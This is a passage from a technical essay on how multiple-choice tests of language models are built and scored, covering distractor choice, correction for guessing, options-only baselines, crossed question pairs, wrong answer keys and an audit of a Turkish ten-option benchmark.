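| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X 4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |

The last three are Korean models. In the full setting, EXAONE fell from 81% to 14%. In the easy setting, it was two points ahead of A.X with 4 options and 24 points behind with 100. HyperCLOVA X and A.X changed places in the same way in both settings. With only 30 misspelt sentences, the leads at 4 options are within the uncertainty, so those results are near-ties. The gaps between EXAONE and A.X at 100 options are much too large to be explained by the small sample.

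Lee and Son attribute the drops mainly to the difficulty of ranking so many similar sentences. To check whether long prompts alone could explain them, they added thousands of tokens of irrelevant text while keeping the options the same. Scores for the Gemini models and A.X barely changed. HyperCLOVA X's score fell by up to 48 points in the easy setting with English padding and a hundred options, and EXAONE's by up to 19.

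The sampling formula suggests that the added distractors don't fully explain EXAONE's result in the easy setting. If each misspelt sentence had a fixed rank among the candidates, a model that scores 99.8% with 4 options should still score about 94% or more with 100, but EXAONE scored 71%. The fall from 81% to 14% in the full setting is well within what the formula allows. With 100 options in the full setting, HyperCLOVA X chose one of the first 20 sentences about 70% of the time and EXAONE about 60%, which points to the position preferences described earlier. A hundred-option list thus tests how well a model handles long lists as well as what it knows. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem but takes a hundred computations.

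### Correction for guessing

Part of every fall with more options is simply that lucky guesses become rarer. The usual remedy assumes that a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly among all k options for the rest. Its accuracy a is then p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Correcting for chance turns an accuracy of 70% with four options into 60%, and chance level into 0%. Lee and Son report both the corrected and the raw accuracy. The correction makes little difference to EXAONE's drop in the full setting, where its corrected accuracy falls from 75% to 13%.

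The formula fails when the model has partial knowledge. Recall the model that can rule out seven of nine false answers and orders the remaining three answers, including the true one, at random. Its knowledge stays the same however many distractors the tester draws from the nine:

| Distractors | Options | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 69.4% | 59.3% |
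| 9 | 10 | 33.3% | 25.9% |

With three distractors, the corrected score implies that the model knows 59% of the answers, although it never knows one outright. The model guesses among the options it can't rule out, and when the list is short, the gold answer is often the only one left.

The correction can also lower the score too much. Model B fully knows half the facts, but its corrected score with three distractors is 42%. The correction is based on a 25% pass rate for the other half, but Model B passes only about 12% of the time there, because 500 wrong answers always score higher than the gold answer.

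Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance of a right answer after faulty reasoning as a mixture:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{faulty reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{k}$$

Here λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the tendency to choose the gold answer over these particular distractors despite wrong reasoning. Weak distractors raise s. The correction for guessing in effect assumes that λ is 1, so it removes the second term but cannot correct for the first.

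Their experiments also provide numbers for testing the correction. The researchers took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and dropped distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight. They then trained copies of two models by rewarding right choices, one copy for each number of options. The table shows each copy's accuracy on new questions with the number of options it was trained for, with the corrected score added:

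| Options | Llama-3.1-8B | Corrected | Qwen2-7B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 60.5% | 77.6% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 56.9% | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 60.9% | 55.3% | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 44.5% |

If the models either knew the answer or guessed blindly, the corrected scores would stay level. They fall by 6.5 points for Llama and 10.7 for Qwen, much less than the raw scores, so blind guessing explains most of the raw drop but not all of it. The rows come from different copies, and training may have gone better for some than others.

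Correcting for guessing can change what a study appears to find. Liang and colleagues write that the gap between models widens with more answer options. Between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B, the gap in raw accuracy grows from 29.5 to 29.9 points, but the corrected gap shrinks from 39 to 33.

It is safest to compare models only on tests with the same number of options. The correction for guessing then can't change their order, because it treats every raw score the same way. For comparisons across different numbers of options, the distractors for all the smaller tests can be taken from one large draw.

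### The same distractors for every model?

Distractors that are hard for one model may be easy for another. Suppose two models have 20 rivals each, with none in common. If a tester picks three distractors from the first model's rivals, the first model will score 0% and the second 100%, although both have the same K. Any test that uses one model to select difficult distractors is somewhat biased against that model, and probably against closely related models.

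Letting each model supply its own distractors removes the bias, but the distractors then differ between models. Ammar Khodja and colleagues see an advantage in the semantic and temporal methods because they give all models the same distractors, which keeps the scores comparable. This objection to model-chosen distractors would be weak if the search were exact, because each model would in effect be tested against the whole pool, which is the same for all of them.

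Real searches aren't exact, however, so a model gets an easier test if the search misses the distractor it would score highest. True answers missing from Wikidata make the test harder, because they can be wrongly treated as false and used as distractors. A well-informed model is more likely to score these answers highly, so a search for the most tempting distractors picks more of them than random drawing does, and may lower the best models' scores the most.

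It isn't clear how much models differ in which wrong answers they tend to choose. Guo and colleagues measured the strength of a distractor by its share of a model's wrong answers. They then trained models on two-option questions whose distractor was the strongest for either the model being trained or another model. The model's own strongest distractors gave the best results, but never by much more than two points. Qwen2-7B scored about seven points lower when trained with the weakest distractors than with the strongest. This suggests that models tend to choose many of the same wrong answers, though an effect on training is only indirect evidence.

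A reasonable compromise is to collect the strongest false candidates from every model in the comparison and score all the models on the combined list. Five models with 15 distractors each would give a list of at most 75. Every model is then tested against its own strongest distractors, and the answer set is the same for all of them. If someone tests a sixth model later, the list may lack that model's strongest distractors, which would make the test easier for it than for the first five until the tester adds them and rescores every model.

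A shared list like this seems better than separate ones for comparing models, and a large random sample is also useful for estimating K without favouring any model. Model-chosen distractors are better suited to finding out which facts a single model knows reliably.

Tempting distractors also make progress look slow. Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each against its own most tempting distractors. The larger models did only slightly better. Extending the trend, the researchers calculated that a model would need 20 quintillion parameters for the gold answers to outscore 90% of 20 such distractors. They call this number absurd, and it assumes that only size changes, which hasn't been true of later models.

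### What a wrong choice reveals

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answers Sydney gets the same zero as one that answers Thimphu, even though Sydney is at least in the right country.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, measured how much information this throws away, using 189 models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They adapted a method from the study of human exams called the nominal response model. It gives each model an ability θ, and it gives each option o a basic attractiveness c and a slope a, which sets how the attraction changes with ability:

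$$P(o \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{a_o\theta + c_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{a_{o'}\theta + c_{o'}}}$$

Further terms account for a model's confidence, its preference for certain answer positions and how it guesses on hard questions. The method can then identify a wrong option that mainly middling models choose. In one science question whose right answer is "the Sun", the researchers interpret choosing "Saturn" as a sign of partial knowledge.

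On average, knowing which wrong option a model chose added 101% to the information a question gives about the model's ability. A test marked only right or wrong would therefore need about twice as many questions for the same precision. Fei and colleagues also estimated the ability of models from their wrong answers alone. This ranking correlated at 0.943 with the one based on all the information, compared with 0.979 for a ranking based only on right and wrong. The 0.943 may be partly due to weaker models giving more wrong answers.

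The estimated abilities also agreed with scores from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Across 48 models, their correlation with Arena scores was 0.920, compared with 0.866 for plain accuracy.

The method needs comparable probabilities for all the options, as well as other models' answers to the same questions. It also reduces ability to a single number, which is a drawback for factual knowledge because a model can be strong on capitals and weak on record labels. A tester can apply the basic idea without the full method by listing the wrong answers each model chose, which is more informative when the distractors are tempting.

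## Answering correctly from the options alone

Distractors can be so obviously wrong that an item no longer tests knowledge, as when the gold answer is the only city in a list of months. Subtler versions of this fault are common, and a tester can detect many of them by hiding the question and measuring choice-only accuracy, the share of items that a guesser gets right from the options alone. If this accuracy is above chance, something about the options indicates which one is the gold answer.

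### How the gold answer stands out

An option's length may be a clue that it is correct. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest option is right 46% of the time on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge. One likely reason is that question writers add qualifications to make the correct answer strictly true, and take less care over the wrong ones. Style can also be a clue if a person wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the distractors.

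When the distractors are random names, the main danger is that a model can find the correct answer by picking the most famous one. The random draw described earlier put Donald Trump next to three much less famous people. Questions tend to be about facts that many people have written about, so their answers are usually better known than a random database entry.

The effect is smaller in human-written exams. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) took each question's options without the question, retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest to them in meaning, and assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. Choosing the option with the most passages was right 34.0% of the time on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, and beat chance by 0.9 to 5.9 points on three sets of university exam questions. When models wrote new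 distractors for SciQ, the method's accuracy ranged from 19.4% to 39.0% depending on the model, so machine-written distractors can strengthen the clue or reverse it.

Models seem biased toward famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on four datasets, measuring an option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. In adversarial conditions, where popularity conflicted with truth, the correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option was -0.89. The design probably explains part of that figure, because if the wrong options are the popular ones, a model that errs for any reason will usually pick a popular option.

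Distractors can also point to the gold answer by being variations on it. Suppose a question asks where and when the first modern Olympic Games took place:

- Athens, 1896
- Athens, 1900
- Paris, 1896
- London, 1896

Athens is the most common city among the options and 1896 the most common year, so the option that combines them is the best guess, and it is correct. The writer made each distractor by changing one part of the right answer, so the right answer has something in common with every distractor. Distractors chosen for their similarity to the right answer carry the same risk. When the right answer was Donald Trump, the semantic method described earlier chose three of his children as distractors, who are all connected through him.

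A model can use this last kind of clue only if the options appear together in its prompt, as in letter scoring. Answer-text scoring removes the clue, but an option's length and fame still affect its score. PMI scoring removes only some of the effect of fame.

### A classifier that never sees the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the gold answer from the options without seeing the question. They used a test's own training questions if it had any. Otherwise, they trained on a random half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column below is corrected for guessing, as in the previous section, to make tests with different numbers of options easier to compare.

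| Test | Chance | Choice-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The trained classifier did slightly better on this ten-option test than on the four-option original, even though more options should make guessing harder. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make questions easier to answer from the options alone. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag with many faulty items removed. The classifier did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but models that simply receive the options in a prompt do worse.

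These results show that the options are separable, meaning that the gold answers differ from the distractors in ways a model can learn. They don't show that a model taking the test normally uses those differences. The classifier had practised on hundreds or thousands of answer sets from the same test, with the correct option marked. Without that practice, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. That is still more than twice chance, but far below 41%. And a model that knows the answer has no need of a clue, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. (They propose having the model write its own answer and a second model compare it with the gold answer, which removes the options altogether.)

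The choice-only accuracy of 41% is only a lower bound on how separable the options are, because another classifier might detect differences that this one missed.

It is also unclear how much of this accuracy comes from superficial clues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three tests, without training them for the task. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of science questions. The researchers read 180 of the explanations the models wrote for their ARC answers. In some, the model chose an option because of a trivial feature, such as being the "messiest" number (1.5). In others, it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, or tried to guess the missing question and answer it.

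Guessing the question from the options often worked. When models tried this on ARC, their guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if they picked the right option and 9% of the time if they picked a wrong one. A model's explanation may not describe how it chose, and the model may have seen some of the questions in training. But a model that sees "Paris", "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Toulouse", guesses that the question is about the capital of France and picks Paris has used the fact that the item was meant to test. High choice-only accuracy is therefore a reason to inspect the items, but it doesn't prove that they are worthless.

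### TruthfulQA and its revision

TruthfulQA (2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. One item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Three of its four options are drug use, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, and the fourth is the loss of innocence in children. Only one option can be correct, and two of the drug answers mean the same thing, so a test-taker can rule those out and suspect the third. On 256 of the questions, always picking the odd one out was right 73% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 22% of the time.

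The fault came from using the answers for a new purpose. According to the test makers' note, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, they designed the test for models that write their own answers. They collected many paraphrases of each wrong answer so that graders would recognise it in different wordings. The first multiple-choice version scored each answer separately by its log-probability, so the model never saw that several options were paraphrases of one another. Later testers showed the model all the options at once, which exposed the pattern.

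In early 2025 the makers published a version with two options, one true and one false, so that there is no odd one out. They picked the false answers by hand to match the misconception and, where possible, the length and format of the true answer. They also compared models on both versions and concluded that past scores were probably sound, because the two sets of scores were closely related and nearly all models did better with two options. They argue that capable models should have done better on the old version if its extra options had been giving the answer away.

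The close relationship is fair evidence that the models' rankings were sound. The higher scores are weaker evidence, because random guessing also scores much higher with two options, which could hide the loss of a useful clue.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) shows that other clues remained. Its simple classifier uses six features of an answer's text: whether it opens with a negation such as "No", the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the number of words, their length and their variety. Without the question, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful clue. A quarter of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones, which makes sense in a test of misconceptions because the truthful reply is often a denial.

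This simple classifier's 68.9% is better evidence of stylistic clues than the 83% Chandak and colleagues got with Qwen3-4B. Many TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences that repeat the subject of the question, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine". Hiding the question therefore removes little information, and some of Qwen3-4B's 83% may come from knowing which sentences are true. BEAR's statements would have the same problem, so a choice-only check of BEAR would have to use the names alone.

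The audit also produced a cleaned version of the test, using a program that repeatedly removed the pairs that most helped the simple classifier, retrained it, and put pairs back if they did no harm. The program kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the remaining pairs as on the full test, with a correlation of 0.915. But the procedure removes only differences that the six features capture, and judging by GoldenSwag, a trained language model may find others.

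### WMDP-Bio with and without the shortcut items

O'Brien and colleagues split the WMDP-Bio test by whether models could guess the answers from the options alone. They gave three open models the options for all 1,273 questions, without the questions. The models were right 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time, about twice chance. The researchers classed the 405 items that all three models got right as shortcut items and the other 868 as robust items.

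The researchers also made a version for answer-text scoring, with log-probabilities normalised for length. They excluded 197 items that make no sense without the list, such as those with the option "Both A and C", which left 1,076. These are the results for a model they had trained on unfiltered text, a copy trained on text from which they had removed material on hazardous biology, and a widely used open model:

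| Model | All items | Shortcut items | Robust items | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The unfiltered model scored 30 points higher on the shortcut items than on the robust ones. The whole difference can't be attributed to clues. Three models can all pick the right option because it is the longest, but also because they recognise a well-known fact, and items about such facts would be easy for any model.

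Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models helps to separate these explanations. The filtered model was trained on much less text about the subject and still got 49.1% of the shortcut items right, so clues or general biology are enough to answer many of them. But the unfiltered model outscored it by 24 points on the shortcut items and by only 9 points on the robust ones, so scores on the shortcut items depended more on what the models were trained on. Removing the shortcut items makes the test stricter, but it also removes some items that were measuring knowledge.

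Even the robust items contain some clues. The three guessing models' overall scores imply that they got about 34%, 29% and 27% of these items right from the options alone. Blind guessers would have scored just under 25%, because the split removes the items that all three get right.

The 36.3% in the last column comes from a different selection of items and a different scoring rule, so the drop from 52.8% combines several effects. The model can no longer compare the options with one another, which removes some clues, but its score now also depends on how each answer is worded. The four columns are best read as measurements of four related things, and the difference between any two of them does not measure cheating.

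### Running the test without the question

The simplest control is a question-free baseline. The tester runs the same items with the same model and scoring rule, but omits the question or replaces it with neutral words such as "Answer:". The neutral-prompt results reported earlier for GPT-3 are such a baseline.

Training a small classifier as well is worthwhile because a prompt alone can miss a great deal, as the gap between 23% and 41% on MMLU-Pro shows. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, prompts a model to choose from the options alone and then guess the missing question. It uses a second prompt to check whether the guess means the same as the original, or whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the original too. This helps the tester separate items with a superficial clue from items whose options merely reveal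 the topic.

Evaluations should report the options-only baseline alongside the full score. Subtracting the baseline from the full score would assume that a model doesn't know the facts behind the items it can guess from the options, when it may well know them.

### Matching the distractors

Once the baseline has exposed a clue, the tester can choose distractors that match the gold answer in that respect. Balepur and colleagues give the example of an ARC question about what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

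Distractors should match the gold answer in fame as well as in type. If the answer is Paris, they should be cities like Rome and Madrid rather than Thimphu. The tester should measure fame, for instance by page views, rather than rely on intuition. Zotos and colleagues asked 106 people which options the public would recognise most widely, and their choices didn't match the options' prevalence in Wikipedia. In some sets, the more prevalent options were less recognisable.

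Matching too exactly can introduce a new clue. If the tester always takes one city slightly more famous than the gold answer and one slightly less famous, the gold answer will always rank in the middle for fame. It is safer to sort the candidate pool into broad bands of fame and draw the distractors at random from the gold answer's band.

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recommend that the same person or model write all of the options, in the same way. They cite HellaSwag as a test where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. It had the highest choice-only accuracy they knew of.

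### Crossed pairs

Matching works only for features that the tester has thought of. A crossed pair is two questions with the same two options, where each option is right for one question and wrong for the other. This removes every advantage that an option has on its own, including ones nobody has noticed. A guesser who sees only the options can't tell the two questions apart, so it can do no better than 50% on average.

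Take the capitals of France and Italy, with Paris and Rome as the options. Suppose a model gives these log-probabilities:

| Question | Paris | Rome | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | -1 | -4 | Paris (right) |
| The capital of Italy is | -2 | -3 | Paris (wrong) |

The model picks Paris both times, so its accuracy is 50%. If the test had contained only the French question, the preference for Paris would have looked like knowledge. To see what the model knows apart from this preference, add the right answer's margin on the two questions:

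$$D = \left[S(\text{Paris} \mid \text{France}) - S(\text{Rome} \mid \text{France})\right] + \left[S(\text{Rome} \mid \text{Italy}) - S(\text{Paris} \mid \text{Italy})\right]$$

Here D is 3 + (-1) = 2. If every score for Paris went up by 0.5, the first margin would rise to 3.5, the second would fall to -1.5, and D would still be 2. Any fixed preference for a name cancels because it raises one margin and lowers the other by the same amount. If the country had no effect on the scores, D would be 0, however strongly the model favoured Paris. D is positive here, so the country does shift the scores towards the right capital, though not enough to overcome the preference for Paris on the Italian question.

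Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, built 4,374 items on this principle to test everyday knowledge, such as spatial relations. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. The piano is then on Ali's right after a left turn and on Ali's left after a right turn. Both cases use the same two final sentences, one for each position of the piano, so a model can't succeed by favoring the more natural one.

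Their scoring rule compares each sentence's scores in the two contexts, which are the scores in each column of the example above. Paris scores higher after France than after Italy (-1 against -2), and Rome scores higher after Italy than after France (-3 against -4). Both comparisons are right, so the model earns the full point. Getting only one right would earn half a point, and a model that ignores the context gets 50% on average. The best of 20 open models scored 80%, and people scored 95%.

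The two scoring methods measure different things. The same model gets 50% for its choices and full marks for its comparisons, because it must overcome its preference for Paris to choose correctly, while the comparisons ignore that preference. However, the comparisons can be skewed if one question makes every city name more probable than the other does. D removes this effect as well, because anything a question adds to both names cancels out of that question's margin.

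Crossing doesn't remove clues that depend on the question. A model may link Paris to France because the two words often appear together, without having learned that Paris is the capital. The tester can check for this by keeping the country the same and changing the relation, for example by offering Paris and Marseille as the options for both the capital of France and its largest port.

Crossed pairs can also come from an existing test. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched 7,611 everyday and science questions for pairs in which the gold answer to each question meant the same as a distractor for the other. In one pair, both questions have the options "the sun" and "rain". The first asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second asks what increases moisture. The search produced 820 questions.

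The crossed pairs test whether models owed their rank on the original test to clues in the options. Many of the 12 models, from families such as Llama 2 and Mistral, beat chance on the original questions when they saw only the options. But with the questions visible, the models ranked nearly the same on the crossed pairs as on the original test, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt. A model that relied on such clues much more than the others would have dropped in rank. The order would also have stayed the same if all 12 relied on them to a similar degree, so the result supports the ranking more than it supports the original scores.

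## Questions with more than one correct answer

Crossing two questions cancels a model's preference for a name, but each question still needs one right option and one wrong one. All forced-choice items have this requirement, and many don't meet it. If a distractor is also true, a model that picks it has answered correctly but gets no credit.

### How a distractor can be true

| Why the distractor is true | Question | Gold answer | True distractor |
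|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers are true | Which country borders Germany? | Poland | Denmark |
| It is another name for the gold answer | What was the capital of the Ottoman Empire in 1900? | Constantinople | Istanbul |
| It is coarser or finer than the gold answer | Where was Marie Curie born? | Warsaw | Poland |
| The fact has changed | Who is the president of the USA? (written in 2020) | Donald Trump | Joe Biden, from January 2021 |
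| The database has a gap | What is the Statue of Liberty made of? | copper | iron, if the database lists only copper |
| The question is negative | Which country does not border Germany? | Spain | Kenya |

The first row is an example of a many-valued relation, in which one subject has several true objects. A tester can filter out the other true objects if the database lists them all. Different ways of writing the same answer are harder to catch. Wikidata's lists of alternative names would connect Constantinople with Istanbul, but no list of names would show that two logical formulas are equivalent. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports a logic question whose key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C.

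The tester can look up which places contain which to catch answers that are correct but more or less specific than the expected one. For facts that change, the simplest fix is to put a date in the question. Without a date, a former president is a risky distractor. Correct answers missing from the database are the hardest to deal with, because the filter that removes correct answers from the distractors relies on the same database.

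If a negative question asks which country does not border Germany and the gold answer is Spain, 182 of the other 191 members of the United Nations (excluding Germany itself) are also correct, so a distractor drawn at random from them is a second correct answer 95% of the time. The distractors should instead be Germany's neighbours, whose borders with Germany are recorded in the database. In a negative question, the gold answer, rather than the distractors, is inferred from the lack of a record.

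Some questions have several right answers because they leave out their context. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe one that asks which quality is "NOT listed" as something to consider when choosing an opinion leader for a publicity campaign. Textbooks commonly list all four options, so only someone who knows which textbook the question came from can answer it.

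### Germany's neighbours

Germany has nine neighbours, all of them members of the UN. Suppose the gold answer is Poland and the tester draws m distractors from the other 191 members without filtering. Eight of these are also neighbours, so the chance that an item contains at least one true distractor is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{183}{m}}{\binom{191}{m}}$$

This is the earlier formula for rivals, with true answers in place of the false ones that a model scores above the correct answer. If a model always picks one of the nine neighbours over a false option, and is equally likely to pick any of them, it picks Poland with probability 1/(T + 1) on an item with T true distractors.

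| Distractors | Items with a true distractor | Accuracy, neighbours preferred equally | Accuracy, Poland ranked last of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| 9 | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| all 191 | 100% | 11% | 0% |

The last column is for a model that has also learned all nine but gives Poland the lowest score among them. If it gave Poland the highest score, it would get 100% in every row. A model that has learned nothing about Germany except that it borders Poland would also get 100% in every row, so a less informed model can outscore a better informed one.

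Choosing harder distractors makes this worse. If the tester narrows the pool to 40 countries in and around Europe, including the eight other neighbours, half of the items with three distractors contain at least one other correct answer, as do 90% of those with nine. The model that ranks all neighbours equally above other countries falls to 73% accuracy with only three distractors.

Filtering helps even when the database is incomplete. If the database lists six of the eight other neighbours and the tester removes those six from the original pool, 3% of items with three distractors and 10% of items with nine still contain a distractor that is also a correct answer.

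### When the key is wrong

A model that picks a true distractor is denied credit it deserves. A wrong key has the same effect on correct answers, and it also gives credit for a mistake that matches the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have the wrong key. Model A answers all 1,000 correctly and scores 95%. Model B gives the key's wrong answer to 30 of those 50, perhaps because of a common misconception, and answers the other 970 questions correctly, so it scores 98%.

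Land and Bikel traced a wrong answer key through three tests. In the question, a hawk drops its prey from 180 metres, and the model must find how far the prey travels along its curved path. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro includes this textbook problem as a ten-option question, with 198.7 marked as correct and 209.1 among the distractors. JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two replies, reuses this key. The reply it labels as better sets up the right integral but gives 198.7.

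Gema and colleagues measured how common such faults are in MMLU. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, looking for the original source where they could. Weighted by the size of the subjects, their findings give these estimates for the whole test:

| Fault | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
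| Several correct options | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% |
| **Any fault** | **6.49%** |

The faults are unevenly spread across subjects. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and in 33 of those the answer key was wrong. In Professional Law, 11 of the 100 sampled questions had several correct answers. One likely cause is that the jurisdiction is unclear in MMLU's law questions. Because law is by far the largest subject, those 11 questions account for more than three quarters of the 1.54% in the table. Another sample of 100 law questions could easily change that estimate by a third of a percentage point.

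Faults on this scale can change scores by more than the models differ from one another. On Virology, the ten models compared scored between 55% and 60% on the original questions, and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues stress that the ranking also changes, with Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th place to first. This overstates the change, because the model was 16th among all the models on a public leaderboard but first among only these ten. Among the ten, it rose from eighth to joint first with three others. Only 43 questions were sound, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores on them is just three answers.

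In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key during training. But most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have a second correct answer in addition to the key, so a model can match the key without having seen the question. This is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result.

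Matching a wrong answer key is a better sign of memorisation, because a model that has learned the subject should give different answers. Land and Bikel compared six reward models, which score replies for use in training other models. On tests made of preferred and rejected replies, one model matched the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may overlap with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data isn't public.

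Adding distractors to an existing test can create new faults. In MMLU, the gold answer to a question about the most common way for a virus to kill a cell is that it induces apoptosis, a kind of programmed cell death. MMLU-Pro added an option in which the virus makes the cell explode through rapid replication. This describes lysis, which textbooks cite just as often. The four-option question hid this disagreement between textbooks, but in the ten-option version, lysis is scored as wrong.

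### Five borrowed options

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, September 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Bayram took 12,000 Turkish multiple-choice questions in 58 sections, from the driving licence to theology, and gave each five more options, copied exactly from other questions in the same section.

For each question, a program collected up to 100 candidate options, mostly from questions on similar topics. A Gemma model then chose five, under instructions to avoid other correct answers but to pick five even when the candidates were poor. A program later confirmed the origin of all 60,000 added options, but this check doesn't establish that they are false, since an option that was wrong for its original question may be right for the new one.

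GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4% on the full set, and four smaller models scored between 34.8% and 63.6%. To measure the effect of the added options, Bayram ran GPT-6 Astra on both versions of 981 questions that also appear in an older five-option test. A keyword rule identified negative questions by Turkish words such as *değil* ("not") and *hariç* ("except").

| Questions | Number | Five options | Ten options | Change (points) |
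|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 981 | 93.7% | 83.1% | -10.6 |
| Negative | 250 | 88.4% | 64.0% | -24.4 |
| Others | 731 | 95.5% | 89.6% | -5.9 |

Fewer lucky guesses explain only 0.8 points of the fall, by the usual correction for guessing. GPT-6 Astra got 115 questions right with five options and wrong with ten. Among these, it chose a borrowed option on 102, chose an original distractor on 11 and gave no valid answer on two.

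A model may choose a borrowed option because it is tempting or because it is also correct. Results on the negative questions suggest that the second reason was a major one. These questions make up a quarter of the shared questions but account for more than half of the net loss, and 64 of the 66 answers lost on them went to borrowed options. Negation itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% on negative questions and 93.7% on the rest across all 6,200 questions of the five-option test. On the full ten-option test, it scored 62.6% and 88.0%, respectively. The four smaller models had gaps of 21 to 32 points on the ten-option test, but Bayram didn't run them on the five-option version.

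If scores on the negative questions had fallen no more than scores on the others, the overall fall would have been 5.9 points instead of 10.6. Some of those 5.9 points may also come from distractors that are correct, and some may come from the difficulty that extra options are meant to add.

Two reviewers then checked 200 of the 12,000 questions and marked every option they thought defensible. About half of the sample was negative, compared with a quarter of the whole set. Their final records differ a good deal:

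| Judgment | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the key is correct | 152 | 119 |
| Several answers are correct | 47 | 31 |
| One answer other than the key is correct | 1 | 25 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 25 |
| *Both the key and a borrowed option are correct* | *43* | *15* |

The questions in the last row are also counted in the second row. Weighted to match the full set, they make up 15.6% of questions for the first reviewer and 6.3% for the second, or up to 14.3% if every unresolved question belonged there. If a model chose the borrowed answer on half of these questions, its score would fall by between three and eight points. Because the sample came from the whole set, this is at best a rough guide to the 981 shared questions.

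The audit is weaker evidence than two independent opinions. Both reviewers were native speakers with university degrees, but neither was an expert in all the subjects. Corrections to the second reviewer's records drew on the first reviewer's answers, so their remaining agreement is weak evidence of reliability. Bayram also couldn't determine whether the reviewers had used AI tools, and a script produced some of the second reviewer's entries. The records make it likely that borrowing created second correct answers, but they don't show how many.

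The two versions differ in more than the number of options. The five-option test kept the options in their original order, while the ten-option test shuffled all ten. The shuffle changed the relative order of the original options in 973 of the 981 questions and the letter of the gold answer in 892. The ten-option prompts were also longer, and the two versions were run on different days. Each question ran only once per version.

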